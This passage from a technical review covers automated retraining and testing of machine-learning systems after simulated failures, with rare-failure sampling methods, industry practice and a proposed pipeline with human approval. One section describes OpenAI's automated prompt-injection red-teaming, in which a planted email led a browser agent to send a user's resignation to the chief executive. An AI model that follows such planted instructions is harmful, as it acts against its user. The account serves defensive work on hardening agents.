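Comparing two models takes more examples because both accuracies are uncertain. With feedback after every commit, the basic method needs about 642,000 examples. If the team also requires the new model to change fewer than 10% of the old one's predictions, the difference in accuracy can vary much less, and 67,000 are enough. Only the examples on which the models disagree need labels. This reduces the work to about 2,200 labels per commit, which takes about three hours at five seconds each.

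The researchers tried the system on eight successive versions of a program that classifies emotions in text. The basic method would have needed 44,268 test examples for a tolerance of two percentage points, but only 5,509 were available. With the shortcuts, that was enough, because successive versions never differed on more than 10% of their predictions. The system finally chose the seventh version, not the eighth, a choice consistent with their accuracy on the test data.

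In closed-loop simulation, the oracle labels each run automatically, so testing mainly takes computing time. The team can't reduce that time by running only the scenarios in which the models differ, because it has to run the new model to find them. But it can draw new random scenarios for every candidate, so the test set need not become less reliable through reuse. This works only if the new scenarios are different enough from the old ones. For example, Luo and colleagues' sealed test set used 20 street scenes, so putting new pedestrians in the same streets would renew only part of it.

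### Sampling rare failures more often

Importance sampling draws more of the dangerous scenarios and corrects the result with the weight p/q, as cross-entropy sampling does. Here p is a scenario's probability in ordinary operation and q its probability in the test. The estimated failure rate from n runs is:

(1/n) Σᵢ C(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Suppose 1% of drives cross a junction in heavy rain, where the old model fails 10% of the time, and it never fails elsewhere. Its overall failure rate is 0.1%, so 1,000 random runs would produce about one failure. If the team instead draws 90% of the 1,000 runs from rainy junctions, about 90 will fail. Weighting each failure by 0.01/0.9, or about 0.011, and dividing the total by 1,000 again gives an estimate of 0.1%.

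Suppose retraining fixes the rainy junctions, but the new model fails in 10% of drives into a low sun, which make up another 1% of drives. Its overall failure rate is still 0.1%. If the team keeps the same sampler, only about one of its 1,000 runs will have a low sun. The team will then have a 90% chance of finding no failures and estimating a rate of zero. If it finds one, that failure will have a weight of 9.9, making the estimate about 1%, ten times too high. The estimates are right on average, but any single one is almost useless. With 1,000 randomly sampled drives, the team would have had a 63% chance of finding at least one failure.

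Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) point out in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* that a sampler has to cover every region where failures occur, but building one usually requires the information it is supposed to provide. A team can limit the effect of a poor sampler by drawing half of its runs from the ordinary distribution. No weight can then exceed 2, so the test needs at most about twice as many runs as random sampling.

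#### Learning from weaker versions

Uesato and colleagues built their sampler from data on earlier, weaker versions of the same model, which fail more often. During training, they recorded each run's starting conditions and whether it failed, then trained a network to predict the probability of failure from those conditions. During testing, they drew starting conditions at random and were more likely to keep those with a high predicted probability of failure.

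The learned sampler needed 750 runs for a simulated car and 15,000 for a humanoid to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three 95% of the time. Random sampling needed 11,000 and 510,000. The researchers also compared 50 versions of the humanoid saved during training. Random sampling found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. The version chosen using the learned sampler was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen using random sampling.

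The method assumes that earlier versions of the model fail in ways related to the final one. This is plausible within a single training run but less so after a repair, because retraining is meant to remove the old failures. The failures that remain, or that retraining introduces, are more likely to be different in kind.

#### Neural bridge sampling

Sinha and colleagues' neural bridge sampling does not rely on an earlier model's failures. For each model, it starts from the ordinary distribution and moves towards failures in stages:

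1. Draw scenarios from the ordinary distribution ρ₀ and run them. Each run gets a safety score f(x), and a run fails if its score is γ or lower.
2. Define a new distribution that favours low scores: ρₖ(x) = ρ₀(x) · exp(−βₖ · max(f(x) − γ, 0)). If βₖ is 1, a run that passes by 2 gets a factor of 0.14, while a failure keeps a factor of 1.
3. Resample the scenarios according to these factors, then vary them using the slope of f, which shows which changes lower the score. The term ρ₀ keeps the scenarios from becoming too improbable.
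4. Estimate the ratio between the total weights of the new and previous distributions, increase β and repeat until enough scenarios fail.
5. Multiply all the ratios by the share of failures in the last stage.

For example, four ratios of 0.1 and a final failure share of 10% give a failure rate of 1 in 100,000. Each of these numbers is much easier to estimate than the failure rate itself. The "neural" part is a network that transforms the successive distributions so that they overlap more, which makes the estimates of the ratios more accurate.

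Sinha and colleagues used neural bridge sampling to compare two programs that drive a simulated racing car. The programs' average scores were almost identical, at 903 and 899, but the first scored below 150 in about 2.5 of every 100,000 runs, and the second in about 0.95. A team that compared only averages would have slightly preferred the program that failed more often. With the same number of simulations, random-sampling estimates of these failure rates typically varied by about as much as the rates themselves. Neural bridge sampling cut this variation to 48% of the rate for the first program and 35% for the second, which was enough to show which one was safer.

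The method is too slow to run on every merge. The experiments used 50,000 to 100,000 simulations each, and at five minutes per run, 50,000 would take 100 machines about 42 hours. The method also needs the slope of the safety score, which many simulators can't provide. For the racing car, the researchers had to train a separate model to approximate it. Since the method follows falling safety scores, it may miss a small group of failures surrounded by scenarios that the model being tested passes easily.

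### Forecasting failures that the test did not contain

A team can also use near-failures to predict failures it has not yet seen. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give each test input a risk score and look at the ten highest. They assume that the share S(τ) of inputs scoring above τ follows a simple rule at the high end:

log S(τ) ≈ aτ + b

They fit this line to the ten scores and extend it. If one input in 100 scores above 3 and one in 1,000 scores above 4, the line predicts that one in 10,000 will score above 5. With only ten scores, the forecast depends heavily on which inputs the evaluation happened to include.

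Schwarzer and Niekum show that such forecasts typically overestimate the risk, which is the safer error, but can underestimate it if the evaluation misses a rare type of failure. In one experiment, a program has to reach a goal in a small grid, and about 0.15% of the grids are full of traps. About 86% of evaluation sets contain none of these grids, while the much larger deployment set contains about three.

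Schwarzer and Niekum trained models to make their failures easier to forecast. At each step, a program randomly splits a pool of tasks into a small evaluation set and a large deployment set. It uses the evaluation set to forecast the highest risk scores in the deployment set, then adjusts the model to reduce the forecast's squared error. At first this often made models more predictable by making them worse, so they blocked any adjustment that would directly raise a task's risk.

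They tried the method on the grids and on a small language model that had to keep a password secret. On passwords the language model had not trained on, the method cut the squared error of the forecast for the worst prompt by a factor of about 60, while ordinary training to reduce risk cut it by a factor of less than 20. On new grids, the two methods improved the forecasts by factors of 14 and 15. A simple correction afterwards raised these factors to 52 for the new method and 26 for ordinary training.

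Both experiments were small, and the researchers had put the rare failures into the training pools themselves, so the results don't show whether the method works for rare failures that arise naturally. If a type of failure is missing from both the evaluation and the training pools, neither the forecast nor the training can account for it. A team could reasonably reject a model because of a high forecast, but a low forecast is weak evidence that the model is safe.

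### Keeping the scenario suite affordable

Every repaired failure adds a permanent test to the suite, and often several variants. With 100 failure scenarios, 13 runs of each and five minutes per run, the suite takes 108 machine-hours for every candidate model. Teams can reduce this by running only a selection of the tests, but they will miss some failures.

Ali, in *Testing Deep Learning Systems*, reduced a set of 32,580 simulated roads used to test two lane-keeping networks, DAVE-2 and Chauffeur. The method divides each road into straight and curved sections, groups the sections by their shape and by how the car drove along them, and keeps the roads that contain the most representative section of each group. This removed 89% of the roads for DAVE-2 and 88% for Chauffeur, but kept only 73% and 75% of the failures. A random selection of the same size would have kept about 11% or 12%.

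The results varied widely between groups of tests. In one group of 944 roads, the method kept 33, including only 7 of DAVE-2's 16 failures. In another group of 953, it kept 187, including all 4 failures. These failures had already occurred, so the figures don't show whether the method would keep the roads on which a retrained model fails for the first time.

Birchler and colleagues instead predict from a road's shape whether the car will leave its lane, and skip the tests they expect it to pass. Compared with random selection, this avoided half of the unnecessary tests and found 35% more failures. But for a program with a moderate driving style, their most consistent type of predictor identified only 65% of the failing tests. For a more cautious program, it identified 57%, and 77% of the tests it marked as failing passed. Selection may therefore become less reliable as retraining makes a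 model safer.

The predictors also transferred poorly between programs. Those trained on the moderate program were right 68% of the time on average, but those trained on the cautious program and applied to the moderate one were right only 41% of the time. A retrained model probably resembles its predecessor more than these two programs resemble each other, so the drop in accuracy may be smaller. Still, a team should check a predictor on some random tests of the new model before relying on it.

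Because test selection misses some known failures, a team can use a selected suite to reject a model early but not to accept one. It could run the original failure and the selected tests on every candidate, then run the full suite only on those that pass. It would run the large random sample for estimating the failure rate last, because that step takes the most computation and a fixed test set becomes less reliable each time it is reused.

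## How much is automated in practice and why people do the rest

The most automated retraining loops on record are at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, and OpenAI, which retrains a program that operates a web browser. The evidence for these loops comes from the companies themselves. Surveys and interviews show much less automation elsewhere. In many teams, people still choose the scenarios, watch the simulations and decide what to do about a failure.

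### Waymo's two loops

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (December 2025) describes three machine-learning systems. The Driver controls the car, the Simulator generates traffic and sensor readings, and the Critic evaluates the driving. Waymo adapts all three from one large model. The adapted versions are too big to run in a car or to simulate hundreds of millions of miles, so Waymo trains smaller models to reproduce their behaviour.

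The inner loop runs entirely in simulation. The Driver practises by reinforcement learning, as in *World Engine*, and the Simulator and Critic supply the situations and the rewards. The outer loop starts with real trips:

1. The Critic goes through the records of driverless trips and flags poor driving.
2. Waymo generates better behaviour for the same events and trains the Driver on it.
3. Waymo tests the changes in the Simulator, and the Critic checks whether they fixed the problem.
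4. Waymo releases the new Driver only after a safety review finds no unreasonable risk.

By August 2026, when Waymo published *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, its Critic was examining the millions of miles its cars drive each week, along with tens of billions of simulated miles. Passengers and local residents also report problems. Software labels the relevant data, and Waymo then retrains its models and tests them in simulation before the safety review.

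Waymo says that its automated loop lets engineers concentrate on "the most complex edge cases", so some failures evidently still need a person. People also take part in the release decision. *Safe to Deploy* describes twelve acceptance criteria Waymo applies before a safety-relevant software update, a move into a new area or the introduction of a new vehicle. The criteria combine measurements with qualitative evidence because Waymo considers no single metric sufficient. A steering committee and a safety board help decide whether the remaining risk is within the company's targets.

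This is Waymo's own account, and it does not report what share of flagged events an engineer reviews, how often the generated behaviour turns out to be wrong, or how long one pass takes. Without those figures, readers cannot tell whether software handles nearly every failure from start to finish or mainly sorts events for engineers to work on. Waymo also reports less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers have, but that result depends on the sensors, the maps and the choice of roads as well as the retraining.

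The shared origin of the three systems is a possible weakness. If the large model gets a situation wrong, the Driver may handle it badly and the Critic may fail to flag the error. Waymo acknowledges that without a good Critic, the Driver risks "grading its own homework". A separate system in the car also checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo has not published how often people find bad driving that the Critic missed, which an outsider would need to know to judge whether these safeguards are enough.

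Huawei's production test of *World Engine* is the closest comparison from another driving company, but it covered only one round of retraining, not a permanent process.

### OpenAI's browser agent

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a similar loop for a browser agent, a model that reads web pages and emails and clicks and types for the user. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a page or message so that the agent follows them instead of the user's request.

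OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to invent such attacks. This attacking model proposes a hidden instruction and sends it to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacking model uses the record to improve the instruction, and can repeat this several times before settling on a final version. In one successful attack, it planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

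OpenAI then trains new versions of the agent against the best attacks, giving priority to those that currently succeed. By December 2025, it had released one such version to all users of the browser. Some attacks also revealed weaknesses outside the model, such as in the monitoring or the model's safety instructions, and OpenAI uses these findings to improve the rest of the system. So there is a choice between retraining and another remedy here too, but OpenAI does not explain who makes it.

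The loop clearly runs from simulated failure to released model, but its effect is hard to assess because OpenAI gives no success rates for attacks on the old and new versions and does not describe the tests that the new version had to pass. OpenAI says that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

A browser agent is probably easier to retrain this way than a car, because a simulated email contains the same kind of text as a real one, while a simulated street only resembles what a camera would see. The agent's failures are also easier to detect automatically. A program can check whether the agent sent a resignation letter, but deciding whether a car braked too late for a pedestrian takes a more complicated requirement and sometimes a person's judgement.

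### What ordinary teams do

Older studies found that little of this was automatic a few years ago. *A Study on the Challenges of Using Robotics Simulators for Testing* (Afzal, Katz and colleagues, 2020) surveyed robotics developers in November 2019. Of the 82 who completed the survey, about 85% had used simulation for testing. Only 42 had tried to include it in their automated tests, and 33 of those had run into difficulties.

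Rzig and others counted 4,031 machine-learning projects on GitHub in 2022, and Bernardo and colleagues report that only 37% of them used any CI service. That share may have changed a lot since then. The figure is also weak evidence about retraining, because a project can use CI to check that its code runs without testing how its model behaves.

For *Industry Practices for Challenging Autonomous Driving Systems with Critical Scenarios* (2023), Song, Engström and Runeson held ten interviews in 2022 with 13 people from seven companies in Sweden. The selection of test scenarios was "still dominantly manual" at the time. Very few interviewees used search programs to find failures, although all were interested. One manufacturer tested every software change on scenarios recreated from recorded drives, so regression testing was further along than the search for new failures.

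In *From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, 2026), 21 practitioners at one large carmaker assessed 17 research papers on testing. The carmaker already used methods that approach rare failures in stages, much as neural bridge sampling does. The practitioners thought that searching for differences between two versions of a driving system would suit their regression testing. But their tools could not yet run large searches, because many scenarios came from driving logs and could not be freely changed.

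Song, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *In the Driver's Seat*, interviewed nine specialists from nine companies in six countries. Some of these companies added newly recorded road situations to their test scenarios. However, one engineering manager hoped that vehicle logs would one day flow continuously into testing and development, and another participant expected future tools to select tests and identify problems with less manual work. The study is better evidence of what the problems are than of how common they are, because it had only nine participants and the researchers knew or had worked with most of the participants' companies.

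Outside the car industry, *Beyond the Control Equations* (2026) examined the code in 141 public repositories of robot-control software instead of asking people about it. Of these, 90 showed some evidence of testing, mostly in simulation. In most cases, someone ran the simulation by hand and watched what the robot did. Only one repository had predefined scenarios or scripted paths for repeated tests, and explicit oracles were absent. Companies rarely publish their internal test systems, so they may do better than these repositories.

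None of these studies was designed to examine how a team gets from a simulated failure to a retrained model. The closest evidence comes from a few answers to other questions. At one of the seven companies in Sweden, engineers made difficult test cases by rotating images or hiding part of an object, then used them to test and improve a perception network. In *Ensuring Robustness in ML-enabled Software Systems* (2025), a survey about models already in use, 21 respondents recommended "manual or automated model retraining" when a model goes wrong. This was the most common answer, but it combines manual and automated retraining, so it doesn't show how many teams had automated the step.

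A program can easily start a training run, but people are still needed to work out whether a particular failure calls for one and what the training data should contain. The literature review *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) found that automatic responses to problems in deployed systems consist mainly of guardrails and automated retraining. It recommends a catalogue that would match each diagnosed cause to a suitable repair, which suggests that most existing systems retrain without diagnosing the cause.

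### Why people still do the rest

Practitioners in these studies were mostly explaining why testing is difficult. We infer that the same difficulties are also why people still retrain models by hand, and this inference is stronger for some difficulties than for others.

#### Simulators that need attention

An automatic loop needs a simulator that can run unattended, and many of the developers Afzal and colleagues surveyed in 2019 did not have one. One developer had to connect a physical screen to a server before the simulator would work properly. Another used a program to click the buttons in the simulator's window. When a simulator crashed, it sometimes left processes running in the background, and after enough crashes these could stop further tests until somebody cleared them.

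Respondents also complained that they could not repeat a simulation exactly, and the later measurements of flakiness in CARLA show that the problem persisted in newer simulators. In the nine-company study, a tester described critical failures that occurred only occasionally and were hard to reproduce under the same conditions, and the participants knew of no good general solution.

Some practical obstacles have become smaller. *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025) reports on new tools for generating and running tests at the robot maker ANYbotics. Developers there said the tools reduced manual effort and made creating tests faster, although installation still needed "a few manual steps".

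Realism remains a harder problem. Five practitioners at the carmaker rated twelve open questions for importance and urgency on a scale from 1 to 5. How to show that a simulation is credible scored 4.2, behind only two questions about testing networks that turn sensor data directly into steering, which scored 4.4. A team that doubts its simulator has good reason to look at each failure before training on it, since otherwise it could teach the model about situations that don't exist.

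#### Requirements that a program can't check

A search program needs an exact definition of failure, and teams often don't have one. The people interviewed in Sweden said the description of the conditions in which a car must work was often ambiguous. It might list rain, fog or a dry road with no measure of how heavy the rain is, how thick the fog is or how dry the road is. Engineers then have to choose the limits themselves before they can search within them.

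Even with a working search, practitioners may not know what to do with the results. Two interviewees from one company were sure that a search would find many unsafe scenarios, but said these would not be very useful until they could interpret them. Others worried that the scenarios would be too improbable to matter. Practitioners in the carmaker study had similar doubts in 2026 about a method that rewards a search when requirements such as speed limits are violated. They found the resulting scenarios hard to interpret and possibly unrealistic.

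Although neither group was discussing training data, it follows fairly directly that people who can't say why a scenario counts as a failure also can't say what the model should have done instead. In most of the robot-control projects, a person decides whether the robot failed by watching it, so that person is the oracle and has to be present for every run.

#### The cost of training

Bernardo and colleagues asked open-source contributors why CI is harder for machine learning. They sent a survey to 5,007 people from 47 projects and received 155 replies (3.1%) from people in 30 of those projects. Most of the projects make general tools, such as the library scikit-learn, so few respondents were probably retraining models for robots or cars.

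Respondents mentioned the need for more computing power in 32 answers, making it one of the most common complaints. One said that large models need graphics processors, which most CI services do not provide, so the team has to set up and maintain its own machines. Another described a choice between paying for larger processors and testing less. Of the 118 respondents who worked on large projects, 76% wanted a build to take less than 30 minutes.

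Post-training in *World Engine* took 11 hours, or 22 times that limit, even though its model was small. A team therefore can't retrain as part of an ordinary build. A long run can start automatically at night, so its length doesn't explain why a person has to start it. Its length better explains why teams don't retrain after every failure and why somebody has to decide which failures justify a run.

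Teams may also decide to leave a failure unfixed. Two participants in the nine-company study said limits on time, equipment and schedules restricted their testing, and such limits can lead companies to accept known weaknesses.

#### Separate teams

The people who find a failure often can't retrain the model themselves. At one company in the 2023 study by Song and colleagues, a special team of test engineers analysed the system, planned the tests and chose the scenarios. Another company had recently begun to involve developers in this work because the developers knew the design better.

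Investigating a failure can be harder when several companies build one car. In the nine-company study, Song and colleagues report that a failure that is hard to reproduce often requires test teams, system owners and suppliers to work together. Getting the vehicle logs can also be slow. One engineer described logs that someone had to transfer by hand, or that were incomplete because the car was in another region. Laws on moving data across borders may require a company to store the logs locally and remove sensitive information.

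None of these participants said the division of work prevented retraining, but it could. A carmaker that buys a perception network may have neither the training data nor the right to change the network. In that case, its testers can only report the failure and wait. Fremont and colleagues were at first in a similar position with Boeing's TaxiNet.

#### Tools that stop at the failure

*An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks* (2025) observes that existing tools can detect a problem in a network but often do not explain its cause in depth or resolve it, which leaves that work to the user. Of the 17 papers that the carmaker's practitioners assessed, 16 were about generating difficult scenarios. That figure exaggerates the imbalance between work on testing and work on repair, since the researchers had searched for papers on testing and not on repair. Still, the practitioners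 said they had no common framework for comparing the methods and deciding which to adopt, and another scenario generator would not fill that gap.

*Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026), an interview study, shows why the next step is hard to automate. One team trains a model, runs it on all its data and looks for examples with unusually high loss, where the model's answer is far from the label. The team treats these as probable labelling mistakes and corrects them before the next round of training. This finds more mistakes than people could find by hand, but the model learned from the same kind of labels and may share their errors.

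A real failure can produce the same signal. If a pedestrian detector misses someone in a dark coat, the loss is high although the label is right. A program that relies on the loss alone can't distinguish this from a labelling mistake, and if it "corrects" the label to match the model's output, it removes an example the model should be trained on. One interviewee in the car industry said "we cannot automate everything", and people there still inspect some data by hand because automatic checks miss certain defects.

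In *It Comes in Notebooks*, Shome, Cruz and colleagues (2026) offer a more general explanation. They interviewed 13 practitioners in Europe, mostly from technology, healthcare and finance, about turning experimental models into working products. Developers often build the first version in a computational notebook, a document in which they run a few lines of code at a time and look at the result. They notice odd values and strange graphs as they go, so they don't write automatic checks for them. When the code later has to run without them, they need to write software to do this checking. Shome and colleagues call the postponed work "oversight debt".

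The interviewees listed 23 kinds of change this involves, including tests for bad data, checks that stop a faulty pipeline, and alerts when a model's predictions look wrong. They also said the technology changes so quickly that a team may have to replace its tests soon after writing them, which is a reason to postpone the work further.

The study did not cover simulation, but the explanation fits the TaxiNet shadow and the orange cones that Zhu and colleagues' detector missed, since people noticed both by looking. A team that automated the rest of those loops would have missed both unless it had thought to test for shadows or colours in advance. Ali found a related gap in 300 open-source deep-learning projects. Their test suites grew as the projects matured, but tests of the models themselves were underrepresented.

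#### Responsibility for the release

The last decision in the loop is whether to use the new model. Participants in the nine-company study used requirements, coverage and mileage targets to decide whether they had tested enough. Two said that they relied partly on engineering experience when the results were unclear. One added that there is no formula for what "safe enough" means for a whole vehicle, since the answer may depend on ethical, legal and organisational considerations.

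Legal responsibility also affects how much a company tests. A specialist interviewed in 2022 said that a supplier of driving software has limited responsibilities and may concentrate on scenarios known to cause trouble. The manufacturer is responsible for the whole vehicle and has to show that it can handle every relevant scenario, including ordinary ones.

Retraining makes this harder because it can change the model's behaviour anywhere. An interviewee from a small consulting company said engineers often don't fully understand how a change relates to the test scenarios, "so we have to test them all". The carmaker's practitioners asked how they could reuse safety evidence when models change rapidly and cars receive updates over the air, and rated the question 3.8 out of 5. Until they have an answer, people have to rebuild much of the safety case for every retrained model, at least partly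 by hand.

Teams that run other kinds of machine-learning systems also keep people involved. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) cites interviews in which practitioners described routinely monitoring their models, referring problems to a person and withdrawing bad releases. A team running a web service can withdraw a bad model within minutes, after it has made some wrong recommendations, but a car running a bad model may hit someone in that time. This is a strong reason to require approval before a model is released to cars.

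Better software could remove most of the other obstacles to automation, but a company might want a person to approve each release even if its simulator were perfect and its requirements exact. That approval requires a person at the merge gate, but not throughout the loop. A program could confirm a failure, prepare the data and train a candidate model overnight without putting anyone at risk, as long as nobody installs the model in a car before the review. Waymo's published process roughly follows this pattern.

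## What an automatic pipeline would need

Each step in an automatic pipeline needs a defined result and a defined point at which it stops and alerts someone. The procedure below combines methods from the earlier sections, starting with a failed run and ending with an accepted or rejected model. Its thresholds are examples that a team would adapt to its own system.

```
on each failed run:
    record = SAVE(run)
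    if CONFIRM(record, released_model):
        cause = DIAGNOSE(record)
        queue.add(record, cause)

when TRIGGER(queue):
    batch = queue.take()
    for attempt in 1, 2, 3:
        remedy    = CHOOSE(batch, earlier_attempts)
        material  = BUILD(remedy)
        candidate = CHANGE(released_model, material)
        verdict   = TEST(candidate, released_model, batch)
        if verdict is ACCEPT and a person approves:
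            RELEASE(candidate), keeping the old version ready
            return ACCEPTED
        if the budget is spent: leave the loop
    give the batch to a person
    return REJECTED

at every step:
    write the input, output and decision to the audit trail
    if the step's handover condition holds: pause and call a person
```

| Step | Input | Output | Stops when | Calls a person when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
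| Save | Failed run | Failure record | Every field has a value | A version or log is missing |
| Confirm | Failure record | Failure rate and validity | It has finished 30 reruns, a run with a reference driver and a run in a second simulator | A severe failure doesn't recur, the simulators disagree or the reference driver also fails |
| Diagnose | Valid failure | Tested cause | Removing a suspected cause lowers the failure rate, or five suspects have made no difference | It finds no cause, or the cause is in the code, labels, requirement or simulator |
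| Trigger | Diagnosed failures | Batch to repair | The queue holds one severe failure or 20 with the same cause, or the month ends | The released model has a severe failure |
| Choose | Batch and training set | Order for new data, or proposed uncertainty set | One remedy fits | No remedy fits, or the proposal changes the uncertainty set |
| Build | Order or approved set | Labelled scenarios, or new design problem | It has filled the quota or spent the budget | Checks reject more than half of the scenarios |
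| Change | Released model and new material | Candidate model | The development score stops improving | Training crashes twice |
| Test | Candidate, old model and test scenarios | Accept or reject | The candidate fails a test or passes them all | Results conflict or are uncertain, or the candidate passes |

A severe failure that doesn't recur in 30 reruns goes to a person, because a failure that happens in 5% of runs, for example, has a 21% chance of not appearing in any of them.

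### The failure record

To let someone repeat the run months later, the record needs the scenario's parameters, the random seed and the exact versions of the model, simulator, requirement and oracle. *Building a Scalable, Reproducible, Evaluatable, and Closed-Loop Simulation Environment Foundation* (Xiong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the design of a cloud platform for training robots that would also store the layout of the objects, the control frequency and a checksum of the model's weights. A checksum is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.

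The seed may not be enough to reproduce the run, as the flaky CARLA scenarios showed, so the record should also include the sensor readings, the model's outputs and the position of every object at each step. Engineers can then study the failure even if it never recurs.

A program can also use saved positions to check an old run against a new requirement. If a team tightened TaxiNet's limit from 1.5 to 1.2 metres, a run with a largest deviation of 1.4 metres would change from a pass to a failure without being simulated again. The team would need to have saved its passing runs as well as its failures.

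### When to start retraining

Retraining after every failure would waste most of the computing budget, because each new model needs a full set of tests. These tests take about 2,600 machine-hours in the estimate below. Repairing 20 failures one at a time would take about 52,000 machine-hours of testing, but repairing them together would take about 2,600 if the first candidate passes.

The team should group failures by tested cause rather than by appearance, so that one remedy can suit the whole batch. The pipeline also needs a scheduled run, because 19 failures with 19 different causes would never reach the threshold of 20.

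A severe failure, such as hitting a pedestrian, can't wait for the end of the month. But retraining and testing take days, so if the released model has the fault, a person should first restrict its use, for example by keeping the cars off certain roads in the rain.

*CTML* (Ahmed, 2026) proposes another trigger, a change in the data a deployed model receives. Its framework, Continuous Testing for Machine Learning, uses a statistical test to compare new data with old. In a case study with synthetic data for industrial machines, Ahmed raised the temperature readings by 10°C and added a constant error to another sensor's readings. The accuracy of a model that predicts breakdowns fell from 92% to 74%, and the framework recommended retraining.

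That recommendation might be wrong. Ahmed says that such changes could come from the seasons or from a sensor that has lost its calibration. If the sensor is at fault, the team should recalibrate it, because a model retrained on the faulty readings would become inaccurate again once someone fixed the sensor. A change in the data should therefore trigger a diagnosis before any retraining.

### More data or a new uncertainty set

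The program can order new data if the system passes when it receives true values and the training set has few similar cases. It can propose a new uncertainty set if the failure lies outside the current one, or if two rounds of new data have not lowered the failure rate. The last condition keeps the pipeline from endlessly ordering data that doesn't help, which could happen with Luo and colleagues' quotas.

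More pictures of obstacles would not shorten the car's stopping distance in the earlier weak-braking example, so the program would propose a larger set. It should also report how much more slowly the car would have to drive, so that a person can decide whether the extra safety justifies the lower speed.

### Budget, rollback and audit trail

The budget should limit the number of candidates as well as the computing time. Suppose a candidate that is no better than the old model has a 5% chance of passing the tests by luck. If the pipeline tries three such candidates, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 14%.

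Rollback means returning to an earlier version after a bad release. The team has to restore everything that changed together, not only the network's weights. Ghosh and colleagues, for example, designed a controller around the errors of one particular network. Restoring an older network without its matching controller would create a combination nobody had tested. The old failures would also return, so the team would have to restore any restrictions that applied to the older version. It would also have to check any newer candidates trained from the withdrawn model, since they may have the same fault.

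The audit trail is a log that the pipeline can add to but not edit. It links each model to its training data, the failures that data came from, the test results and the person who approved the release. If engineers later find a bug in one version of the simulator, they can look up every scenario built with it and every model trained on those scenarios.

The log should also distinguish a failed test from one that crashed. Ahmed's procedure labels the two differently and sends an alert for either. A merge gate that counted only failures might accept a model because the simulator had stopped working partway through the tests.

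### How far the published designs got

FOCETA, an EU-funded research project, developed a system for automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself from a drop-off zone to a parking space. *Simulation-based Safety Assurance for an AVP System incorporating Learning-Enabled Components* (Esen and Liao, 2023) describes the project's "continuous engineering loop". Its tools translate requirements into temporal logic, search for dangerous scenarios and run them in a simulated car park. The researchers also fine-tuned a network that detects pedestrians and other objects, using a training objective that penalises unsafe errors. Afterwards, fewer pedestrians were partly outside the boxes the network predicted, but this improvement came from the new objective, not from failures that the search had found.

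The network's training data did not include animals. When the network missed one, a separate monitor detected the miss and signalled the car to stop. Esen and Liao say that engineers could collect images of animals and retrain the network, but do not report doing so. They also describe using records of simulated runs to revise the requirements and the operating conditions. Of the four designs, only this one feeds test results back into the system's assumptions as well as its training data.

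*Continuous Integration of Neural Networks in Autonomous Systems*, by Steffen, Zohren and colleagues, describes how a student racing team in Dortmund automated the other end of the loop, from retraining to installation. The team's network recognises the coloured cones beside a racetrack. The pipeline retrains it whenever somebody adds images, changes the training program or changes how that program alters images. It then tests the new network on recorded images and installs it if it does better than the old one.

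Automation sometimes cut the time to produce a model from 48 hours to 8 by removing 40 hours of waiting for someone to start the next step. The computation itself took as long as before. Accuracy rose from 18.37% to 91.83% after the students tried dozens of set-ups, mostly changing how they processed the images before and after classification. Automation made those experiments easier, but the students still had to decide what to try.

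The students' merge gate tests networks only on individual images. They point out that two networks with the same error rate can affect a race differently if one confuses a single colour of cone and the other makes mistakes evenly across colours. They planned to test new networks together with the software that maps the track and plans the route, but had not yet done so.

| Design | Working parts | Parts only described |
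|---|---|---|
| Esen and Liao, parking | Scenario search, simulation, monitoring, fine-tuning with a safety objective | Retraining on the missed animals |
| Steffen and colleagues, racing | Automatic training, testing on images, replacement of the old network | Testing with the rest of the driving software |
| Ahmed, machine maintenance | Checks on data, model and processing speed; recommendation to retrain | Automatic retraining and rollback |
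| Xiong and colleagues, robots | One simulated task with recording of the robot's movements | Diagnosis, new data from failures, automatic retesting, rollback |

Xiong and colleagues propose the most complete plan. Their platform would sort failures into errors of perception, language, planning, control, physical contact and generalisation, then create new tasks for each type. Early versions would rely partly on people to label the failures.

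None of the four designs took a failure from simulation to an accepted model. Luo and colleagues came closer by repeating a cycle of testing, new data, training and model selection, though they had chosen the type of failure in advance. Waymo reports a complete loop but gives few details.

### What one pass would cost

*CriticalScenes* (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, 2026) gives processing times for creating training scenarios from ordinary driving recordings. The program rebuilds a recorded street in 3D, puts one of the vehicles on a collision course with the car and works out how the car could steer or brake to avoid a crash. It then produces the matching camera images.

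Rebuilding a street takes a median of 59.2 minutes. After that, each scenario takes about 15 seconds to plan, 35 seconds to render and 120 seconds to clean up, or about 2.8 minutes in total. The researchers accepted an average of 3.55 scenarios per street, so the cost of each is:

59.2/3.55 + 2.8 ≈ 19.5 minutes

This leaves out work on the scenarios they rejected. They made 1,060 attempts on 53 streets, and 979 produced a path that a vehicle could follow. They selected 259 varied ones to render and accepted 188. Based on the median for every street, rebuilding took about 52 hours, planning 4, and rendering and cleaning 11. The total was therefore about 68 machine-hours, or 21.7 minutes per accepted scenario. Adding scenarios to streets already in the library would take about 5 minutes each, including work on rejected scenarios.

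People still have to look for distorted images that the automatic checks miss. The paper doesn't report how long this takes. If a person spent two minutes on each rendered candidate, 100 accepted scenarios would need up to 4.6 hours of inspection.

The scenarios are a small part of the whole cost. The table shows the machine time for one pass that repairs 20 failures, assuming five minutes per simulated run and a target failure rate below 1 in 10,000:

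| Work | Machine-hours |
|---|---|
| Rerun 20 failures 30 times each | 50 |
| Build 100 training scenarios | 36 |
| Run 100 permanent failure tests 13 times each | 108 |
| Run 30,000 random scenarios | 2,500 |
| Total without training | about 2,700 |

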